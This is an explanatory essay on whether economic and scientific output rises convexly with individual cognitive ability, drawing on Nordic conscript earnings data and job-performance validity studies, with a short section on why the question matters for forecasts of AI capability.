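# Whether output rises convexly with individual cognitive ability

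## The question and the shapes the curve can take

Psychologists use "cognitive ability" to mean what tests of reasoning, vocabulary and arithmetic measure. People who score higher on these tests earn, invent and publish more on average. Few researchers dispute this, but they disagree about the shape of the relationship. Suppose three engineers differ in ability by equal steps. If the second step adds more output than the first, output rises convexly with ability, and the most able few matter a great deal. If it adds the same amount or less, able people are still valuable, but output does not rise faster at the top.

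Researchers have studied this question using conscription records, personnel files, patent registers and lists of scientific papers. They disagree partly about the facts, but much of the disagreement arises because they use one word for different curves or compare studies that measured different things.

### Scores, standard deviations and percentiles

An ability score is a person's result on a cognitive test. The raw count of correct answers means little alone, so testers restate it relative to the other people who took the test, usually in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On an IQ test the average is 100 by convention and one SD is 15 points, so an IQ of 115 is +1 SD and an IQ of 130 is +2 SD. Testers scale the results to fit the bell-shaped normal curve, on which about 84 percent of people are below +1 SD, 97.7 percent below +2 SD and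 99.87 percent below +3 SD. Roughly one person in 740 is above +3 SD.

A percentile is a rank, so someone at the 84th percentile scored higher than 84 percent of people. Equal steps in SDs are unequal steps in percentiles. The first SD above the average covers 34 percentiles, the second about 14 and the third only two. On a chart drawn in percentiles, everyone above about +2.3 SD therefore falls in the last point, and the argument about convexity is mostly about those people. Test scores are ordinal, meaning that they rank people but the size of the gaps between them is a matter of convention, so neither unit is the natural one.

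### Linear, constant-percentage, convex, concave

If a worker of average ability produces 100 units a year and workers at +1 SD produce 120 on average, the rest of the curve could still take different shapes, including these three.

| Average output at an ability score of | 0 SD | +1 SD | +2 SD | +3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| Constant-percentage | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |
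| Faster still | 100 | 120 | 207 | 516 |

On the linear curve, each step adds 20 units. On the constant-percentage, or exponential, curve, each step multiplies output by 1.2, so the amounts added grow from 20 to 24 to 29. On the last curve, the multiplier also grows, from 1.2 to about 1.7 to about 2.5. (The formulas, with *s* for the score in SDs, are 100 + 20*s*, 100 × 1.2^*s* and 100 × 1.2^(*s*²).) A curve is convex if each step adds more than the step before, so the constant-percentage curve and the last curve are both convex. A curve is concave if each step adds less than the step before, as in 100, 120, 132, 138.

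The word "disproportionate" fits either of the convex rows, and this causes a lot of trouble. At +3 SD the constant-percentage worker produces 173 units against the linear worker's 160, a difference of 8 percent, at a level of ability that one person in several hundred reaches. Ordinary noise in the data could easily hide it. The faster curve stands at 516. So a researcher who shows that a constant-percentage curve fits better than a straight line has established convexity in the strict sense, and has given no support at all to the picture of a few people who outproduce everyone else several times over. The opposite confusion also happens. Economists often plot the logarithm of earnings, and on a logarithmic scale the constant-percentage curve is a straight line. Someone who reads "linear" off such a chart has found the middle row of the table and taken it for the top one. (The faster curve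 bends upwards even in logarithms.)

A percentage return to ability is also unclear unless the size of the increase in ability is given. Carl Shulman, a researcher on advanced AI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that the average return to cognitive ability in income is "only one or two percent", with more effect at the tail and in technical professions. He did not say how large an increase in ability he meant. If he meant one SD, ability has little effect on income. If he meant one IQ point, the return compounds over the 15 points in an SD to between 16 and 35 percent, a range that includes the 20 percent in the table.

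A real curve can change shape along its length. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023), a draft marked as very preliminary, compares the test scores of Finnish conscripts with their earnings at ages 35 to 45. It reports that the average earnings rank climbs steeply across the lowest cognitive scores, rises in an almost straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability, and steepens slightly at the top. The steepening at the top is more visible when earnings are measured in euros. Ranks are evenly spaced by construction, so they compress the large gaps in money between high earners. The choice of unit can therefore make a curve look more or less convex, even when the underlying data are the same.

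The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives one possible reason for a convex relationship. Scientific output might be the product of motivation, intelligence and creativity, or of a long sequence of steps that all have to go right, so that a small improvement in every factor makes a large improvement in output. With three factors, raising each by 10 percent raises output by 33 percent, but raising only one of them by 10 percent raises output by just 10 percent. Multiplication therefore makes the effect of ability convex if ability raises several factors together, or if able people also tend to have more of the other factors. Whether either condition holds is an empirical question.

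### Output and reward

Output is what a person produces, such as papers, patents, working code or units of work. Reward is the pay, prizes or rank the person receives. Earnings are much easier to find in government records than output is, so much of the evidence about output is actually evidence about reward, which can be high or low relative to output.

The difference between performance and reward is clearest in contests, where a runner who finishes a fraction of a second ahead takes the whole prize. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives an example from chess, where the Elo rating system converts a gap in strength into an expected score. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the chess program Komodo was rated 3358 in 2016, which gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent in a single game. If we ignore draws and treat that as its chance of winning each game, its chance of winning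 a five-game match is about 99.8 percent. Komodo plays no better in the match than in the single game, and its chance of winning is higher only because the win is awarded under a different rule.

Scientific discovery has a somewhat similar structure. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, Albert Einstein proposed light quanta, explained Brownian motion and introduced special relativity. The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* cites him to argue that near the top of the human range, a slight edge in intelligence brings a huge difference in accomplishment. One reader replied that Einstein found so much undiscovered physics because he was somewhat ahead of everyone else, and that we can learn almost nothing from this about what intelligence can do in absolute terms. This is a good objection, because if a rival would have reached the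 same theory a few years later, Einstein only brought it forward by those years, yet he got credit for the whole theory. The post's argument also depends on his edge being slight, but the post gives no measurement of it, so this is a guess.

Reward can also rise more slowly than ability, or stop rising with it. Linköping University (2023), summarising a study of Swedish men, reported that normal salaries respond clearly to cognitive ability but top incomes do not. The study also found that differences in prestige between accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament were unrelated to their ability. Because it measured pay and prestige rather than output, the study does not show that ability adds nothing to what a judge or a doctor produces.

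Even output can be hard to attribute to one person. In the same interview, Shulman said that some researchers add more than ten times as much as the average employee, and that managers can add enormous value because they multiply the work of everyone under them. If a manager adds ten times as much as the average employee, that is due partly to the manager's ability and partly to the job.

### Two directions of reading

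The average output of people with a given score and the average score of people with a given output are different curves, and one can be convex while the other is concave.

In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) asked the second question about Swedish men, using pay in place of output. They noted that earlier work had examined how job success rises with ability, but not the converse. They calculated average ability at each level of pay for 59,000 men who had taken the military's compulsory test. Ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at around +1 SD. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. Terviö, who calls this method the "flipped-axis" approach, applied it to his Finnish data and found no plateau at the top. Average ability was flat up to about the 40th percentile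 of earnings and then rose more and more steeply to the very top.

The two countries differ, then, on a matter of fact. But neither flipped curve directly shows how pay rises with ability, as a constructed example illustrates. Suppose ability scores and the logarithm of earnings both follow the normal curve, log earnings have an SD of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.4. Average earnings then grow by a factor of e^(0.4 × 0.5), about 1.22, with each SD of ability. This is a constant-percentage curve, and so a convex one. In the same population, the average ability score of people who earn *E* is (0.4 / 0.5) × ln(*E*/*M*), where *M* is median earnings. If the median is €30,000, people on €30,000 average 0 SD, those on €60,000 average +0.55, those on €90,000 average +0.88 and those on €120,000 average +1.11. Each further €30,000 goes with a smaller rise in ability, so this curve is concave.

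Keuschnigg and colleagues hypothesise that ability is concave in income among the relatively successful, which is consistent with income being convex in ability. An outright plateau, where ability stops rising with income, does not follow from convexity alone and needs a separate explanation.

Luck and traits other than ability can skew the distribution of output, so a skew like the one in Lotka's law, where a few scientists write a large share of the papers, does not by itself show that ability has a convex effect. In *Talent vs Luck*, Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda (2018) simulated the careers of 1,000 people with normally distributed talent, and the 20 most successful ended up with 44 percent of the total success.

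The simulation is also an extreme case of how the two directions can lead to different conclusions. Everyone starts with 10 units of capital, which stands for success. Over 40 simulated years, lucky and unlucky events move about at random. An unlucky event halves the capital of the person it hits. A lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to that person's talent, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the average is 0.6 and one SD is 0.1. In a typical run, the most successful person finished with 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average, while the most talented, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. The rules do favour talent, because a lucky event multiplies capital on average by one plus talent, which is 1.6 for a person of average talent and 1.7 for a person one SD above. But this advantage is small compared with the effect of luck, so anyone who looked only at the winners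 would conclude that talent hardly counts. Pluchino and colleagues chose these rules for their simplicity and did not estimate them from real careers, so their model shows that luck can produce a heavy skew, but not how much of the skew in real careers is due to luck.

### Why the question comes up about AI

Some writers on AI expect that if output climbs steeply near the top of the human range, a machine modestly better than the best researchers might turn that lead into a decisive one. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) identifies the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using its ability to improve AI. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence* similarly argues that the timeline depends on how much AI contributes to its own development, which depends on the relationship between intelligence and productivity.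 Those who expect a decisive lead cite human evidence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that people differ very little in absolute terms (most can repeat between three and seven digits backwards), but that these small differences do much to determine who does cutting-edge research. The post about Einstein argues along the same lines. Others doubt that the curve keeps rising. Noah Smith collected several of their views on his blog Noahpinion in 2026. One is from the AI researcher François Chollet, who compares gains in intelligence to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve past some point. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, think that trained people already forecast events such as elections about as well as chance allows. Smith leaves the matter open, but adds that AI could raise productivity enormously even if individual intelligence has diminishing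 returns, because data centres can run as many copies as their owners pay for.

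## Test scores and later earnings: conscripts in Sweden and Finland

For decades, almost every young man in Sweden and Finland took a cognitive test for the army at about 18 or 19, before he had a career, and tax registers later recorded his earnings. Keuschnigg, who led the Swedish study, points out that surveys usually miss top incomes, while the registers cover everyone. Yet the Swedish and Finnish results differ for top earners, the group that matters most for this question. The data cover only men, and they measure earnings rather than output.

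### The Swedish plateau

*The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011) describes the test that Swedish men born between 1965 and 1974 took. It had four parts of 40 questions each, on synonyms, induction, metal folding and technical comprehension. The army converted the results into a single grade from 1 to 9 on a stanine ("standard nine") scale, where the intended average is 5 and each grade is half an SD wide. Grade 9 covers everyone above +1.75 SD, by design about 4 percent of the population. Conscripts at +2 SD and +3 SD therefore both get a 9, so the Swedish grades don't measure differences among the most able few percent.

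Keuschnigg and colleagues started with 670,203 men who entered the Swedish labour market between 1991 and 2003, according to the methods passage quoted in Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals of* (2023). They kept men who took the test in years when at least 90 percent of each cohort enlisted, and whose pay they could follow for 11 years around the age of 40. This left 59,387 men, or about 594 in each percentile of pay.

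In this sample, test scores plateau at around +1 SD once pay reaches about 600,000 kronor a year, according to Fortune (2023). Pay keeps rising steeply beyond that point. According to Linköping University, the top 1 percent of earners make twice as much on average as the top 2 to 3 percent, although they score slightly lower.

The plateau is unlikely to be due to chance. Ability varies by about 0.9 SD among men on similar pay, so the average ability of 594 men has a standard error of about 0.04 SD. Noise of this size could explain the slight dip at the very top, but not the absence of a half-SD rise.

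"+1 SD" is also a little high. The average grade in the sample was 5.45, not 5, and the SD was 1.98, so if the plateau is at about grade 7, it is +1 SD on the army's scale but only about +0.8 SD relative to the other men in the study. In *IQ & Income*, the blogger persistentruminator examined the paper's figures for pay at different career stages and found no pay percentile with an average grade more than one SD above the median of 5.

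### What a straight line predicts

Many readers took "only +1 SD" as the surprising part of the Swedish result. It isn't surprising, as a simple calculation shows.

Suppose ability follows the normal curve and each man's earnings rank is converted into SDs in the same way, so that the 90th percentile becomes +1.28. If the two correlate at 0.4 and are linearly related, average ability at any level of earnings is 0.4 times the earnings score. At the 90th percentile of earnings, it is 0.4 × 1.28, or +0.51 SD. The top 1 percent of earners average +2.67 on the earnings scale, so their average ability is +1.07 SD, close to the Swedish figure. People at the top of one scale are nearly always less extreme on another that correlates with it imperfectly, so this pattern can arise without diminishing returns to ability.

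On the straight line, average ability doubles between the 90th percentile and the top 1 percent. A higher or lower correlation changes both averages but leaves their ratio at about 2.1, so no correlation above zero can account for the flatness. This matters because the correlation of 0.4 is an assumption. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) uses a much larger Swedish data set and finds that ability and birth year together explain 18 percent of the variation in log monthly wages, which allows a correlation of up to 0.43. They explain only 5 percent of the variation in log annual earnings, which allows a correlation of up to 0.22.

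In Sweden, then, average cognitive ability plateaus among top earners. Keuschnigg and colleagues expected this, and Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the theory they drew on, a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu. In the model, agents with different levels of skill go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next one more likely. If this feedback is strong, the agents with the most successes have less skill on average than those who did moderately well. Highly skilled agents are rare, and the feedback adds little to their results because they would have succeeded anyway. Moderately skilled agents are common, and those with a lucky start take many of the top places.

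Average ability can level off among high earners even if ability above +1 SD keeps raising pay. Persistentruminator distinguishes average ability at each level of pay from average pay at each level of ability, but still takes the plateau as a sign of diminishing returns. Suppose pay is the product of two factors. The first depends on ability and grows by 35 percent with each SD. The second is luck, and it has the heavy tail typical of top incomes, where luck twice as large is always eight times as rare. (In symbols, log pay is 0.3*A* + *L*, where *A* is ability and *L* has an exponential tail with rate 3.) Beyond a certain level of pay, doubling the pay makes able and less able men rarer in the same proportion, so the mix of abilities stays the same and average ability levels off at +0.9 SD (3 × 0.3). Average pay still rises by 35 percent with each SD of ability, without limit.

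In that example, ability plotted against pay is flat at the top, even though pay plotted against ability is convex throughout. The Swedish plateau is therefore good evidence that something other than test scores determines who gets the very highest wages, but it does little to show whether the return to ability declines.

### Finland and Norway

Terviö checked the Swedish result using Finnish data that he made as similar as he could. The Finnish army's test has three parts, on visual patterns, verbal ability and arithmetic, again with 40 questions each. He found test results for 80 percent of the 591,000 native-born men born between 1962 and 1979. His strictest sample has 336,000 men with a test score and earnings for all 11 years from age 35 to 45, more than five times the Swedish number.

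The Finnish and Swedish curves look almost the same below the top tenth of earners but differ above it, most clearly in the share of men with the highest grade. In Finland, that share keeps rising with earnings and reaches 29 percent in the top percentile. In Sweden, as Terviö describes the earlier paper's chart, it is flat between the 90th and 97th percentiles and falls steeply above that.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö extended the comparison to Norway in *Steeper at the Top*, published in 2024 in the same journal as the Swedish study. Terviö and Bratsberg (2024) put a replication package online in *tervio/steeper-at-the-top*. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), the patterns are very similar in Finland and Norway, with more than 350,000 men studied in each country. The top percentile of earners scores about 1 SD above the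 median earner, who scores about 0.5 SD above the bottom percentile. The slope is steepest at the top, so two of the three Nordic countries studied show no plateau.

The title could be read as claiming more than the data support. Percentiles are unevenly spaced in earnings, so a chart drawn in earnings percentiles gets steeper at the top even if the underlying relationship is a straight line. The table compares Terviö's Finnish averages with the straight-line example.

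| Position in earnings | Average ability, straight line at 0.4 | Average test percentile, straight line at 0.4 | Average test percentile in Finland (Terviö) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | +0.34 SD | 60th | 60th |
| 90th percentile | +0.51 SD | 65th | 68th |
| Top 1 percent | +1.07 SD | 78th | 80th |

The Finnish figures are close to the straight line throughout. The line also predicts the gap of about 1 SD between top and median earners in Finland and Norway. It roughly predicts the share of men with the highest grade, giving 23 percent in the top percentile, and somewhat more if grades rose over the years, as they did in Finland. Terviö is right that average ability rises ever faster with earnings rank, but the relationship need not be especially steep at the top once earnings are on a normal scale.

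The same is true of Terviö's reverse curve, from ability to earnings rank, which is nearly straight except at the two ends. The straight-line example has the same shape. In it, men at the 15th percentile of ability average the 38th percentile of earnings, men at the 90th average the 65th, and the curve steepens at both ends. The curve becomes convex in euros mostly because earnings are skewed.

The Finnish earnings curve departs from a straight line in two ways. One is at the bottom, where the curve is flatter than the line. Terviö suspects mismeasurement, because men who live abroad without registering the move, or who could not work for part of a year, appear in the data with almost no earnings whatever their ability.

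The other departure is in how much ability varies among men with similar earnings. In the straight-line example, the middle half of men spans about 1.2 SD at every level of earnings. In Finland, it spans about 1.5 SD among the lower half of earners and narrows to 0.9 SD at the top. Bratsberg and his co-authors report the same narrowing and add that the lowest scores are almost absent among top earners, while some high scorers earn very little. On this evidence, a good test score is closer to a requirement for very high pay than a guarantee of it. Scores at different earnings levels still overlap widely. A man who outscores three quarters of those at the 10th percentile of earnings would be only slightly above the middle at the 80th.

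### Why the countries might differ

The wage data Terviö used are top-coded, with the median of the top percentile replacing every wage in that percentile. This affects almost 90 percent of the yearly wages of men in the top earnings percentile and fewer than 1 percent of the yearly wages of men below the 90th percentile. Top-coding hides differences among high earners, so if it has any effect on the Finnish curve, it should flatten it near the top. It therefore cannot explain why Finland lacks a plateau. However, a plateau might still begin inside the top 1 percent, where his note cannot show what happens.

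Terviö calls the disagreement a mystery and offers several possible explanations. The birth years differ somewhat, and the Swedish test has four parts where the Finnish one has three, but it is hard to see why either difference would matter only for the top tenth of earners. He also considers motivation, since Swedish men took the test before their service began and Finnish men took it in the first weeks. If some future top earners in Sweden made little effort, their scores would understate their ability. But there is no direct evidence that they did, and they would have to have tried less hard than the men who went on to earn slightly less. The two economies may also really reward ability differently at the top, though Terviö says he cannot think of a mechanism.

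The distinction between wages and capital income looks more promising. Company owners can often take income as dividends instead of salary, and Bastani and colleagues note that high-ability Swedes tend to do this to avoid the progressive tax on labour. If the most able high earners do it most, they drop out of the top wage percentiles and leave less able men behind, which would flatten the curve. But the Finnish tax system gives owners a similar incentive, and Terviö found that leaving entrepreneurial income out of his measure made little difference. The explanation works only if income shifting is considerably more common in Sweden, which neither study measures.

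High pay in particular industries could also contribute. Böhm's *Since You're So Rich, You Must* examines the Swedish financial sector, where wages had risen extraordinarily, and finds that workers' cognitive and other abilities had not improved, either on average or at the top. It concludes that finance workers capture growing rents, meaning pay above what their skills would earn elsewhere. An industry like this fills the top percentiles with people no abler than those just below. But finance could explain the difference between the countries only if it made up a larger part of the top in Sweden than in Finland or Norway.

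Persistentruminator proposes that age resolves the conflict. In the Swedish paper's breakdown by career stage, average ability is nearly flat across the top pay percentiles ten years into a career. After twenty years it still rises there, though more slowly than at lower percentiles. If high ability takes time to raise earnings, a study of younger men would miss the effect. Age may explain part of the conflict, but the main Swedish result uses average pay over 11 years around the age of 40, the same ages as in Finland. Even after twenty years, ability also rises less at the top than a straight-line relationship with pay would predict, since that line should steepen above the 90th percentile when plotted by percentile.

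Sample selection seems at least as plausible an explanation. Keuschnigg and colleagues kept fewer than one in eleven of the men they started with, because they required men to have entered the labour market in a particular period and to have an unbroken record. Terviö found that requiring a complete record hardly changed the Finnish curve, but he did not select men by when they started work. Applying the Swedish selection rules to the Finnish and Norwegian data would be a fairly easy way to test this explanation.

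### What a regression on log wages assumes

Most economists who study ability and pay predict pay from ability rather than ability from pay. They fit the equation log(wage) = *a* + *b* × ability and summarise the result with *b*, the return to ability. If *b* is 0.18, each additional SD of ability multiplies the wage by e^0.18, or about 1.2.

This equation fits a single percentage to the whole range of ability, whether or not one percentage is correct, so a study that reports "20 percent per SD" has not shown that the curve is exponential. Suppose ability makes no difference to wages below the average and adds 0.2 to the log wage for each SD above it. With normally distributed ability, the regression gives *b* = 0.1, or about 10 percent per SD, when the true return is zero in the lower half and 22 percent in the upper half. A man at +3 SD earns 82 percent more than a man of average ability,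 but the fitted line puts him only 46 percent above the average-ability man's actual wage. To test the shape, a researcher has to let the slope vary, for instance by adding a squared term or by plotting average wages at each score.

Lindqvist and Vestman examined the shape of the relationship between cognitive ability and wages in a sample of 14,703 Swedish men aged 32 to 41 in 2006. They had each man's cognitive test score from conscription and a psychologist's interview rating of his persistence, social skills and emotional stability. In a regression with both measures, one SD of cognitive ability was associated with 8.9 percent higher wages and one SD of the interview rating with 6.9 percent. Log wages rose linearly with the interview rating but convexly with cognitive ability, so the percentage return to cognitive ability was larger at higher levels of ability.

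This is the strongest evidence for convexity in the conscript data, because a curve that bends upwards in logarithms means that the percentage gain in earnings increases with ability. The plateau was also found in Sweden, but both results can be true, since one gives average earnings at each level of ability and the other gives average ability at each level of earnings. However, Lindqvist and Vestman describe the return as low at low levels of ability, and a curve that is flat at the bottom and then rises at a steady rate is also convex. Such a curve would give no reason to expect an extra reward between +2 and +3 SD, a range that the nine-grade scale cannot resolve. Lindqvist and Vestman also left out the self-employed, some of whom earn a great deal.

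At the 10th percentile of earnings, the interview rating had two and a half to four times as large an effect as the cognitive test score, partly because men with low ratings were more often unemployed. The test score had the higher return among skilled workers who were not managers, while the interview rating had the higher return among managers and unskilled workers.

### Earnings, capital income and occupation

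Bastani and colleagues used the same army test for a far larger group, about 1.28 million Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975, and compared their scores with their income from 2005 to 2007. Men who scored one SD higher had about 20 percent higher labour earnings, or roughly 1.2 percent per IQ point. Shulman's "one or two percent" therefore fits the Swedish data well if he meant IQ points.

For income from capital, such as interest, dividends and realised gains, the coefficient was 0.56, about three times that for labour earnings. Bastani and colleagues round this to 60 percent per SD, but converting it from logarithms gives 75 percent. At that constant rate, each SD adds much more money than the last. If a man of average ability has 100 kronor of capital income, the first SD adds 75 and the second adds 131, compared with 20 and 24 for the same amount of labour earnings. The regressions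 use the logarithm of income, so they assume a constant percentage gain and do not test it. Capital income is also a weak guide to what a man produces, because it depends on how much he has saved and on asset prices.

In their regressions in dollars, one SD of ability was associated with $6,634 more in annual labour earnings, and with $5,402 more after they excluded the top 1 percent of earners. The top 1 percent therefore account for nearly a fifth of the slope. For capital income, the same exclusion reduced the slope from $1,694 to $602, a drop of almost two thirds. It hardly changed the estimates in logarithms, which compress large incomes, so a researcher who works only in logarithms can easily overlook how much the top earners contribute to the slope in dollars.

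Coming from a prosperous family does not fully explain the association. When Bastani and colleagues compared brothers, the coefficient for labour earnings fell from 0.18 to 0.14. Because the army tested few women, the study used school grades to include them. An increase of one SD in average grades was associated with almost the same increase in earnings for women as for men.

Abler men earn more mainly because their education differs and they enter better-paid occupations, such as engineering or medicine. Among men with the same level and field of education, the coefficient for labour earnings dropped from 0.18 to 0.08. Among those who also worked in the same one of 113 occupational categories, it was 0.03. The small remaining difference might mean that ability adds little to what people produce within a job, or that employers pay people in the same job similar wages even when their output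 differs a lot. Earnings data cannot separate these two explanations.

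## Test scores and performance on the job

Personnel psychologists, who study how employers choose staff, measure performance on the job instead of pay, and they usually treat its relationship with test scores as a straight line. Their evidence counts against a plateau at high ability, but it is much weaker for distinguishing a straight line from a gentle upward curve.

### How a validity study works

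Researchers test job applicants and later measure how well those hired do the work, or they test and assess people already in the job. The correlation between scores and performance is called the test's validity. At a validity of 0.3, workers who score one SD above average on the test perform 0.3 SD above average. "Performance" usually means a supervisor's rating, though some studies used production or sales records, according to Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary of 85 years of research, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*.

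A correlation measures only a linear relationship, so it cannot reveal a curve. As with wages, researchers can look for one by adding the squared test score to a regression, where its coefficient is positive if the curve bends upwards, or by comparing slopes in different ranges of scores.

*Too Much of a Good Thing* (2012), a paper on personality and job performance, points out that two common practices rely on a linear relationship between test scores and performance: hiring from the highest score downwards, and calculating what better hiring is worth. It cites, among other works, a 1990 paper by Coward and Sackett, who examined many validity studies and found that the relationship between ability and performance was linear.

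But a finding of linearity is weak evidence if the study could not have detected a curve. Schmidt and Hunter report that the older studies usually had 40 to 70 employees each. In a group of 60 with normally distributed scores, only one or two people score more than 2 SD above the mean, which is far too few to show what happens at the top.

### Whether more ability keeps helping

Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings*, acknowledged this weakness in the earlier work and used much larger data sets. They compared the "good-enough" hypothesis, that ability helps only up to a threshold, with the "more-is-better" hypothesis, that it keeps helping beyond any such point. Malcolm Gladwell popularised the good-enough hypothesis in his 2008 book *Outliers*.

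Arneson and colleagues used four data sets covering 170,286 people, according to NeoAcademic's *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011). One came from Project A, a US Army study that compared soldiers' aptitude scores with ratings of their job performance. The other three compared college grades with earlier scores on the SAT, a college admission test, or on tests taken at school. Arneson and colleagues first checked that scores did not bunch at the top of the test. They then drew a smoothed curve through the data, tested a squared term in a regression, repeated that test using only people more than one standard deviation above the mean, and compared the slopes in four ranges of ability.

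Performance rose with ability throughout the range in all four data sets. The relationship was often stronger at the top than at the bottom, which suggests a convex curve. The good-enough hypothesis predicts the opposite.

However, this evidence is mostly about students. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Aptitude Tests Really Predict Your Performance?* reports that the SAT data covered more than 150,000 people who entered 110 colleges in 2006, while the army evaluated just over 5,000 soldiers. So only about 3 percent of the people in the study were doing a job. Grades are also a poor measure of the amount of output. Nobody has shown that the step from B to A represents as much extra learning as the step from C to B, and the shape of the curve depends on how those steps compare. The evidence against a threshold does not have this problem, because it only requires that better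 performance gets a higher mark.

One reader of NeoAcademic guessed that high scorers work harder at intellectual tasks because people put more effort into what others think they are good at. If so, effort would rise with ability, and the curve could bend upwards even though ability itself has a linear effect.

### What one SD of ability adds to output

A validity says how far performance rises in SDs of performance. To turn this into output, researchers also need to know how much output varies between workers, which they express as an SD in percent of the mean. Schmidt and Hunter give the formula:

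gain in output = validity × spread of output × difference in ability score

If the validity is 0.3 and the spread is 40 percent of the mean, one SD of ability adds 0.3 × 40 percent, or 12 percent of average output. If the average worker produces 100 units, workers one SD above average in ability produce 112.

The formula assumes that output rises in a straight line with ability, so it gives 124 units at +2 SD and 136 at +3 SD. If output instead rose by 12 percent with each SD, it would be 125 units at +2 SD and 140 at +3 SD. The two estimates at +3 SD differ by only 3 percent, while output among workers of the same ability varies by almost 40 percent of the mean.

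With the numbers above, the constant-percentage curve explains only about 0.05 percentage points more of the variation in output than a straight line does, so a researcher testing for a squared term would need about 14,000 workers to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The typical study of 40 to 70 workers had almost no chance, and even the army's study of 5,000 soldiers had less than an even chance. We should therefore expect studies of these sizes not to reject the straight line, even if the constant-percentage curve is true. A few thousand workers would be plenty to detect a curve on which people at +2 SD produce twice the average, provided that the measure of performance captures the difference.

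### More complex jobs

Output varies more between workers in more complex jobs. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, measured complexity by how much information a worker has to process. They corrected for measurement error and for employers having already screened out some applicants. The SD of output was about 19 percent of the mean in low-complexity jobs, 32 percent in medium-complexity jobs and 48 percent in high-complexity jobs. It was considerably larger still in sales.

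Schmidt and Hunter, who rely on these figures, say the studies behind them measured or counted each employee's output. If output is normally distributed, a manager or professional at the 84th percentile of performance produces 48 percent more than the average one, and for unskilled workers the difference is 19 percent. These percentiles rank performance rather than ability, so the 48 percent combines the effects of ability, effort, experience and everything else that affects output.

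Differences between jobs can produce a convex curve across the whole workforce even if the relationship is a straight line within every job. If the line is steeper in more complex jobs, and everyone works where they produce the most value, the curve for the whole workforce follows whichever line is highest at each level of ability. Such a curve can bend upwards but never downwards. This fits the Swedish earnings data, in which abler men earned more mainly because they entered better-paid occupations. But the relationship is still a straight line among people in the most complex job, so this mechanism gives no reason to think that the same difference in ability matters more among the best researchers than among merely good ones.

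### The dispute over validity

For years, the standard estimate of the validity of cognitive tests was the 0.51 that Schmidt and Hunter reported for jobs of medium complexity. It came from an analysis of more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, conducted for the US Department of Labor. Validity rose with job complexity, from 0.23 in unskilled jobs to 0.58 in managerial and professional ones.

These numbers are higher than the correlations in the raw data because Schmidt and Hunter made two corrections. The first is for unreliable ratings. Two supervisors often disagree about the same worker, and this noise lowers the correlation between ratings and anything else. Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014), in *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings*, defend 0.52 as the best estimate of the ratings' reliability. The correction divides the observed correlation by the square root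 of that number, so 0.20 becomes 0.28.

The dispute is mainly about the second correction, for range restriction. If an employer hires only people with high scores, the staff differ less in ability than the applicants did, so the correlation among the staff is lower than it would be among all the applicants. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argue that researchers, themselves included, had made this correction far too large.

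They argue that the right correction depends on how the employees got their jobs. If an employer hires the better-scoring half of the applicants on the test itself, the spread of scores shrinks to 60 percent of what it was, and the correction raises the correlation by 67 percent. But many studies test people already in the job, whom the employer chose in some other way, such as an interview. Interviews and other hiring methods correlate with ability at 0.5 at most, so they barely narrow the range of ability, and the right correction is usually below 10 percent. Researchers could calculate the correction only from studies that had tested applicants, but they applied it to all the other studies too.

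With smaller corrections, or none, the estimate for cognitive ability fell to 0.31. HumRRO's *Is Cognitive Ability the Best Predictor of Job Performance?* reports that ability tests dropped to fifth place among predictors of performance, behind structured interviews, tests of job knowledge, biographical questionnaires and work samples. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) analysed only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. It found an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections.

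Kulikowski (2023) replied in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select for ability even without a test. They look for education and good interview answers, and people drift towards jobs that match their ability, so the staff in an occupation vary less in ability than the population does. He also objected to comparing 0.51, a figure for jobs of medium complexity, with a figure that mixes all jobs. Oh, Le and Roth had also criticised the decision not to correct for range restriction in studies of existing staff.

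Sackett and colleagues seem right that a correlation of 0.5 between interview and ability cannot restrict the range by much, and Kulikowski does not show that the true correlation is higher. But his point about occupations matters more for the shape of the curve than for hiring. An employer wants to know how applicants for one job differ, and those applicants may already differ little in ability. If the SD of ability among applicants is only 0.7 of the SD in the population, a gain of 12 percent per applicant SD is a gain of 17 percent per population SD.

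The table shows what the competing estimates imply for output. The last two columns use the same average validity for every job, which probably understates the gains in complex jobs and overstates them in simple ones.

| Type of job | Spread of output (SD as % of mean) | Gain per SD of ability, 1998 validities | Gain at a validity of 0.31 | Gain at a validity of 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled | 19% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
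| Semi-skilled | 19% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| Skilled | 32% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Managerial and professional | 48% | 28% | 15% | 11% |

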